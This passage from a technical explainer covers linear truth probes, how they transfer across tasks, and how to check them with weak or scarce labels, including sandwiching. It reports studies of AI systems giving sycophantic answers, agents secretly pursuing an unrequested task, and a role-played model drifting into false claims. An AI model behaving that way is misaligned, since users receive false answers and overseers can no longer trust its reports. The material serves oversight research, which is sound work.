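A supervisor's labels are most reliable on easy questions, but the probe is most useful on hard ones. Suppose the science labeller from the first example marks 95% of the easy half correctly and 65% of the hard half, which still averages 80%. If the mistakes are random, the earlier formula implies that all 1,000 marks give a difference-in-means probe about the same precision as 360 correct ones (1,000 × 0.6²). The 500 easy marks are equivalent to 405 correct ones (500 × 0.9²), so the researcher would get a more precise probe by dropping the hard half. Doing so would probably also remove more of the misconceptions, which are likely to be concentrated in the hard questions. But a probe trained on the easy half will work on hard questions only if the same direction separates true from false in both.

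### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with correctly labelled questions. For example, they trained Llama-2 70B on high-school science and tested it on college science. They used linear probes, fine-tuning, and examples placed in the prompt. Their measure resembles PGR, but its baseline is the strong model without any training:

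gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gained on hard questions by training on hard questions could also be gained by training on easy ones. If a model scores 60% on hard questions without training on either set, 70% after training on hard questions and 68% after training on easy ones, the easy questions recover 80% of the gain. The share recovered was usually between 70% and 100%. Training on easy questions could even work better when the hard questions had noisier labels. Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, whatever the difficulty of the question.

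A later study was less encouraging, but it defined difficulty by what language models find hard. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took the results of thousands of models on six datasets and fitted

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ is a model's ability and β a question's difficulty. They sorted each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most at neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap widened, and some models ended up worse than with no training. The study didn't test probes.

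Both results can be right, because people and models find different questions hard. Kordi and colleagues found that on most datasets, human measures such as school grade had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. Weak supervision is meant for questions that are hard for the labeller but manageable for the strong model, and the human measures fit that case better. If a question is hard for the strong model, the model's activations may not contain the answer. The probes on the quirky models, which were trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, also kept most of their accuracy.

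### Probes that carried over to new tasks

Moving to a different task is a bigger change than moving to harder questions of the same kind. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple affirmative statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols, and first tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. By this low standard, the probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

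They then trained on affirmative and negated statements together and tested the probes for Llama-3.1-8B on material less like the training data. The probes did better than chance on statements joined with "and" or "or", on exam questions from the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, and on trivia. They also carried over to questions whose answers were in an accompanying text. On MMLU, they generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU, so clean statements about simple facts can be better training data than examples of the task. Putting wrong answers among the examples in the prompt made almost no difference.

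In a practical test, the model answered each trivia question 20 times, and a probe filtered the answers. Overall, 55% of the answers were correct. The probe kept 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those were correct. That means it kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. A stricter threshold would have removed more wrong answers, but also more correct ones.

### Probes that did not

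Azizian and colleagues found much less transfer. They had three models answer questions from seven datasets covering trivia, reading comprehension, biology and school mathematics. They trained a separate probe on each dataset to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Probes transferred between similar trivia datasets but mostly failed to transfer between different subjects such as mathematics and biology.

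The directions differed too. In Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the pair that transferred best was above 0.7. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine similarity and how well a probe transferred was 0.59. The researchers also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used.

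These comparisons are weaker evidence than the failed transfers. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.05, so a similarity of 0.4 would suggest that the probes have a good deal in common. Sparse probes can also differ merely because several numbers carry the same information and the penalty keeps one of them in the first probe and another in the second.

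The labels may explain part of the disagreement with Bao and colleagues. A model often gives a wrong answer because it hasn't learned the right one, and it may then represent its wrong answer as true. To catch such answers, a probe must detect something else, such as uncertainty, whose signs could easily differ between arithmetic and trivia. Bao and colleagues also took their trivia answers from the model, but with 20 random samples per question, they would have included many that were unlikely by the model's own estimate.

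In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated them, and translated them into French and Spanish. They then trained new probes on each altered version, so the experiment tests whether the activations still separate true from false at all, not whether a direction transfers.

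On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Their AUROC fell as the text became less predictable to the model, which the researchers measured by its perplexity:

perplexity = e^−(average log-probability of each token)

The slope of this decline was −0.43 for linear probes and −0.64 when the researchers asked the model whether each statement was true, so the model's answers deteriorated faster than the linear encoding did. All four model families showed the same pattern. Some of the decline is unsurprising, since enough typos will make any sentence unreadable. The result for translations is more worrying because translations lowered the AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity, although machine-translation errors may have contributed.

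### Three explanations of a failed transfer

When a probe works on task A but fails on task B, the model may not know the answers to task B. Or it may know them but encode them along a different direction, so that no single direction works for both tasks. Or one direction may work for both, but the probe learned a different one from task A's training data. Better training data for the same kind of probe would solve the problem only in this last case.

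The researcher can distinguish these explanations by training two more probes, one on correct labels for task B and the other on correct labels for both tasks together.

| Explanation | Probe trained on B | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know the answers to B | Fails on B | Fails on B |
| No single direction serves both tasks | Succeeds on B | Fails on at least one task |
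| Task A's training data favoured the wrong direction | Succeeds on B | Succeeds on both |

A non-linear encoding could also make the probe trained on task B fail, so asking the model the questions directly is a useful check.

Negation fits the last row of the table. The early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on affirmative statements got negated ones backwards, although the model had the information needed to get them right. Haller and colleagues found that non-linear probes trained on negated statements did as well as those trained on the originals, and a linear probe trained on both kinds can handle both.

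At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues took a probe trained on their counting statements with lists of two cities and tested it on lists of five. Its AUROC was 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Gaps in the model's knowledge can't explain that difference, though they may partly explain why even the second probe fell well short of 1. A probe trained on both kinds of list would show whether one direction works for both.

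Similar subject matter is a poor predictor of whether a probe will transfer. In the same model and layer, a probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities. But probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on two-step sums.

A combined probe can also succeed on several tasks without finding a direction they share. Suppose true and false statements about geography sit at +2 and −2 along one axis, and those about arithmetic sit at +2 and −2 along a perpendicular axis, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 along each. A geography probe is then right only half the time on arithmetic. Adding the two directions gives a probe that is right 99.8% of the time on both tasks, but it would fail on a third task whose direction is perpendicular to both.

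Azizian and colleagues got similar results. A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as separate probes trained on each one, and so did the sum of the seven separate probes. But accuracy fell substantially when they trained on six datasets and tested on the seventh. Even when they used correct labels from the seventh dataset to find the best mixture of the other six probes, the mixture did worse than a probe trained on that dataset alone. Leaving a whole task out of training is therefore a better test of a general truth direction than training on every task.

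### Lies that please the user

To reconcile the conflicting results, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that models have both general truth directions and ones that work only for particular kinds of statement. The study used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four.

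The probes failed on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The first was sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model changed its answer to match.

For the other kind, the model was prompted to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement counted as the lie, because the user expected a false one. A probe should have scored close to 0 on this test if it tracked literal truth, and close to 1 if it tracked whether the model did what the user expected. The actual score suggests that the probes did neither consistently. Probes trained on these reversed examples and tested on the five ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.28, which means they ranked true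 and false statements in the wrong order more often than not.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one of them. The training data for the earlier probes had favoured the wrong directions, according to the test in the table. But the combined probe can't be following literal truth on all of them, because true statements are labelled as lies when the user asked for lies. Someone who wants correct answers from a strong model would be better off with a probe that failed the reversed test.

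The combined probe was also trained on examples from every dataset, so it may have merged several separate directions into one. An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives weak evidence of this. Steering the model along most of the specialized directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, but steering along the general direction slightly reduced it. The study itself suggests that the general direction may be a mixture of specialized ones.

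The study also offers a better way to compare probes than ordinary cosine similarity, which counts every direction equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. It weights the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the activations in the test data:

similarity = w_A · Σ w_B / √((w_A · Σ w_A)(w_B · Σ w_B))

The cosine similarity between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the test activations, is the correlation between their scores on the test items. For example, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But if the activations have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 0.01 along the second, the weighted similarity is 0.98, and the probes would give nearly the same answers.

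The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Low cosine similarities like those that Azizian and colleagues report may therefore exaggerate how different the probes are, though that can't explain the failed transfers. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because any probe whose scores closely match those of a nearly perfect probe for task B must also do well on task B. Computing the measure also requires the task B probe, which can't be trained without correct labels for that task.

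Training a model to be a chat assistant seems to make transfer to sycophancy harder. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth, excluding ethics, had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A direction found in a base model may therefore be less reliable in the assistant built from it, at least for this kind of lie.

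Training on broad data can help a probe work on tasks it wasn't trained on. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 153,000 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false. They tested the probes on AI agents that were secretly pursuing a second task. After each step, they asked the agent whether it had done anything the user hadn't requested and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". In Kimi K3, the largest model they tested, the linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.89. Adding transcripts kept improving the results up to the full dataset. But every training set drew equally on all 28 sources, so the experiment didn't test the effect of adding more variety.

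### Directions that shift during a conversation

A probe can also fail on a question it would have got right a few minutes earlier. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B with questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They followed each question with "Yes" or "No" and read the activations at that answer. For each question, they then calculated

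margin = score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer

A positive margin means that the probe prefers the correct answer.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two deliberately wrong answers. The probe's margins became negative, so the probe had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which answer was true. To correct this, they trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled according to the facts.

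The new probe still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model gradually took on the role of a spiritual teacher, talked about the power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The margins for questions about chakras turned negative, while those for general science questions stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78% to 0%, but it still got 95% of the general questions right. A conversation about whether the model was conscious had a similar effect, although the correct answers there are more debatable.

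The researchers inserted the chakra conversation, which the model had not written, as if it had already taken place. A conversation that the model did take part in had much the same effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margins switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories changed the margins much less. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in the 4-billion-parameter version, so more capable models may be more prone to it.

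Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and hasn't changed what it knows. That would fit the debate, where the margins recovered as soon as the model changed sides. The role-play study described earlier found a milder effect, since false claims a persona would have believed never scored as high as true ones. The two studies used different models and kinds of conversation. The probes in the newer study also read the model's activations at its answer, where they may be more likely to pick up what the current character would say.

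Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the model got most of the chakra questions right before the conversation began. Some other direction may still have separated the right answers from the wrong ones. To find out, researchers could train a probe inside many such conversations, with correct labels, and test it in conversations on topics left out of the training data. Success would mean that the original training prompts had picked out the wrong direction. If the probe failed, researchers could train another on correct labels from the test conversations, to see whether the activations there still separated true from false.

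## Checking a probe when reliable labels are scarce

Testing whether a probe transfers, and whether it tracks truth rather than belief, requires correct labels, and a researcher who trains on weak labels has few of them. Counting how often the probe and the supervisor agree on new questions takes almost no effort, but it reveals little about the probe's accuracy. A couple of hundred reliable labels can reveal much more if the researcher chooses the right questions to label.

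### What agreement can settle

Let a be the supervisor's accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions and g the share of them on which the probe gives the supervisor's answer. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let v be the share of all questions on which the supervisor is right and the probe wrong. The probe is then right and the supervisor wrong on a share 1 − g − v, so the probe's accuracy is

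p = a − v + (1 − g − v) = a + 1 − g − 2v

Nobody can observe v without correct labels, but it has limits. It can't be larger than 1 − g or a, and it can't be smaller than zero or a − g. Putting these limits into the equation gives

|a + g − 1| ≤ p ≤ 1 − |a − g|

Suppose the science labeller is right on 800 of 1,000 new items and the probe agrees with the labeller on 850. If the probe is right in all 150 disagreements, it gets 950 items right, and if it is wrong in all of them, it gets 650. Its accuracy is therefore between 65% and 95%. More agreement narrows this range but also keeps the probe's accuracy closer to the labeller's 80%. At 98% agreement, the range is 78% to 82%.

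Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues (2023), in *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification*, compute such bounds for several sources of weak labels and more than two possible answers. For a classifier that sorted news stories into four topics, the bounds were 46% and 95%, and the true accuracy was 80%. The bounds were this wide even though the researchers used correct labels to estimate how the weak labels relate to the truth. Without correct labels, researchers have to model that relationship, and any mistake in the model can shift the bounds. Narrower bounds can be useful for choosing between classifiers. On one dataset of tennis videos, choosing the classifier with the best lower bound worked better than choosing one using 100 correct labels.

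Even if a is unknown, the 150 disagreements show that the probe and the labeller can't both be more than 92.5% accurate, because one of them is wrong each time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this kind of reasoning to build alarms for language models that grade other models. Complete agreement never sets off such an alarm, because both graders could be right every time. The alarm would therefore miss a probe that has learned all the labeller's mistakes.

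Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new test with an imperfect older one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) studies a rapid COVID-19 test that missed 15.4% of the infections found by a laboratory test. If the laboratory test finds only 90% of infections, the rapid test's true miss rate is between 20% and 23.9%. The upper figure applies if the rapid test missed every infection the laboratory test missed (1 − 0.9 × 0.846 = 0.239).

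Obradović narrows such ranges by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the older test is wrong, the new one is more likely than not to make the same error. This is plausible for a probe trained on its supervisor's mistakes. In the science example, the probe would repeat at least 100 of the labeller's 200 mistakes, and its highest possible accuracy would fall from 95% to 85%.

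### Adjudicating the disagreements

The researcher can learn more by drawing a random sample of the disagreements and asking someone reliable which answer is right. If the probe is right in a share q of the disagreements, it gains q(1 − g) on the supervisor and loses (1 − q)(1 − g), so

p = a + (1 − g)(2q − 1)

With q at 0.70, the probe's accuracy is 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.40, or 86%. If we take a and g as known, the 95% margin of error from n adjudicated cases is

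1.96 × 2(1 − g) × √(q(1 − q)/n)

For 200 cases this is about 2 percentage points. The six-point gain over the supervisor doesn't depend on *a*. A researcher who labelled questions drawn at random from the whole set would need about 1,550 of them to measure the gain as precisely. This is because the probe and the supervisor agree on most questions, and those can't be used to tell which is better.

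The estimate of the probe's own accuracy does depend on a, and any error in a shifts it by the same amount. If the supervisor's accuracy is really 75%, the probe's is 81%. The error could be much larger if the researcher measured a on easy questions and applied it to hard ones. If a supervisor gets 95% of the easy questions right but only 65% of the hard ones, the estimate for the hard ones will be 30 points too high. Adjudication can expose some of these errors. For example, with q at 0.70, the supervisor is wrong on at least 10.5% of all questions (0.70 × 0.15), so a can't be 95%.

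Some medical studies have counted every agreement between a new test and an older one as correct instead of checking it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns against this in its guidance on diagnostic tests and gives an example with 220 patients. The two tests agree on 211 patients, and the new test is right about eight of the other nine. Counting every agreement as correct gives the new test 219 right answers. It actually has 212, because both tests are wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agree.

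One remedy, which *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* attributes to Meier (1998), is to adjudicate a random sample of the agreements as well. If both answers are right in a share r of the agreements, then

p = g r + (1 − g) q

This removes a from the calculation, but it also loses most of the reduction in adjudication. In the science example, adjudicating 200 agreements and 200 disagreements would give a margin of error of 3.8 points, while adjudicating 400 questions drawn at random from the whole set would give 3.4. Adjudicating only the disagreements is therefore better for comparing the probe with its supervisor, but a random sample of the whole set is at least as good for measuring the probe's accuracy when a is unknown.

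### Adjudicators who make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the adjudicators are right. If they instead repeat 30% of the supervisor's mistakes and are otherwise correct, they will find the probe right in only 49% of the disagreements (0.70 × 0.70), and its six-point gain will disappear. They would also favour a probe that had learned the shared misconceptions over one that had corrected them. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* show the same danger in medicine. Comparisons of two tests' accuracy were strongly biased only when the reference test shared its errors with one of them and not the other.

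More adjudicators with the same training won't fix this. Adjudicators need evidence that the supervisor didn't have, such as a measurement, a worked proof or the original document. They also shouldn't know which answer came from the probe.

A language model can adjudicate thousands of answers cheaply, and the researcher can correct for its errors if their rates are known. Suppose it approves a share h of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If it approves a share k of all the probe's answers, then k = h p + f(1 − p), which gives

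p = (k − f) / (h − f)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates h and f on a small set with correct labels and allows for the uncertainty in both when it tests a model on a large unlabelled set. But the rates may differ between the two sets. With h at 0.9, f at 0.2 and k at 0.802, the probe's estimated accuracy is 86%. If the judge accepts more wrong answers on the unlabelled questions and f is really 0.4 there, the probe's accuracy is only 80%, no better than the supervisor's. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives a version that lets the rates vary between groups of answers, but rates measured on questions people can answer may still be wrong for questions they can't.

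### Many weak labels or a few good ones

Reliable labels can also go into training, and Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, examined how to divide a fixed budget. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a weak label, produced by a small Qwen model, at 10 cents. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. These were the best results for each budget, averaged over three language tasks:

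| Budget | Weak labels as a share of all labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

The best strategy shifted from buying only weak labels on very small budgets to buying only correct ones on large budgets. At $257, the best mixture works out to roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, with about half the money spent on each. Buying correct labels for the questions the model was least certain about raised accuracy at that budget from 77% to 79%, a difference within the range of random variation. Labels chosen this way can't be used to measure accuracy with the formulas above, which need a random sample.

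Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions, 256 or 1,024 correct examples didn't reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. So as the strong model improves, it may make sense to spend more of the budget on label quality.

Mallen and Belrose didn't test probes, but the earlier algebra suggests how the trade-off would work for a difference-in-means probe. If the mistakes are random, a label from an 80% accurate supervisor is worth 0.36 of a correct one, so weak labels are the better buy whenever they cost less than 36% as much. If the mistakes follow a belief that the strong model represents, more weak labels won't help. Mixing in a few correct ones doesn't help much either. When weak labels make up a share m of the training set, the probe gives the right answer where truth and belief conflict only if

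(1 − 2m(1 − a)) s_t² > (1 − 2(1 − m)(1 − a)) s_b²

When a is 0.8 and all the labels are weak, truth has to explain 1.67 times as much variance as the belief. Replacing a tenth of the labels with correct ones lowers this only to 1.5. The 135 correct labels might be more useful if they were kept out of training and used to settle disagreements between the probe and its supervisor, since they can't be used for both. They would then measure the probe's gain over its supervisor to within about 2.3 points.

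### Sandwiching

A researcher can also test the whole procedure on questions that experts can answer but the non-expert supervisors can't. Ajeya Cotra proposed this in 2021 under the name *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and they decide when they have succeeded. The experts check the result only after that. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. The aim is to find a method that works the first time, so that people can eventually use it where no expert can check.

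*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment. Participants answered 100 exam questions from MMLU with the help of an unreliable chatbot. In a second task, they had five minutes to answer each question about a story of roughly 5,000 words.

| | MMLU | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
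| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone, but the participants couldn't reliably tell when they were right. When their combined vote on an MMLU question had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was correct only 81% of the time.

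The experiment was easier than a full sandwiching experiment. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. On each task, the researchers also excluded one of the five participants, who had done better alone than the model. More recently, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) used the sandwiching design to study how people without software expertise can get a model to specify the program they want.

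Neither study used probes. In a sandwiching experiment with a probe, non-experts would label the questions, and the researcher would choose the layer, the penalty and the sign of the direction using only those labels. Experts would then score the finished probe. If the researcher used the experts' labels to choose between probes, the score would be too high, and the method would depend on labels that won't exist in real use. The non-experts' labels would contain mistakes that people actually make, unlike the labels in most weak-to-strong experiments. EleutherAI concludes from its mixed results that anyone relying on weak supervision needs a check more reliable than ordinary human judgement.

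A successful sandwiching experiment is evidence only about questions that experts can answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has correct labels, a method can fail without anyone noticing until it does serious harm. The test questions should therefore resemble the intended use as closely as possible, including any popular misconceptions and any imbalance between true and false answers. The overlap measure of Xue and colleagues needs no labels, but it can only help choose between supervisors that are models.

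### Results that should stop the use of a probe

- A random direction scores about as well when the researcher chooses its sign in the same way. The training has then added nothing.
- The probe's AUROC is below 0.5 on questions with settled answers that the supervisor gets wrong. It is following the supervisor's beliefs on exactly the questions where people need it to be right.
- Independent adjudicators find the probe right in no more than half of its disagreements with the supervisor. It is then no more accurate than the supervisor, whatever the value of a.
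- The probe agrees with the supervisor on almost every new question. At 98% agreement, it can't be more than two points more accurate.
- Accuracy falls to chance on a topic or type of conversation that the training data left out. Real use will include material that nobody tested, and the probe may fail there too.
- In a sandwiching test, the non-experts approve a probe that the experts then find unreliable. The same procedure could approve a bad probe when there are no experts to catch it.
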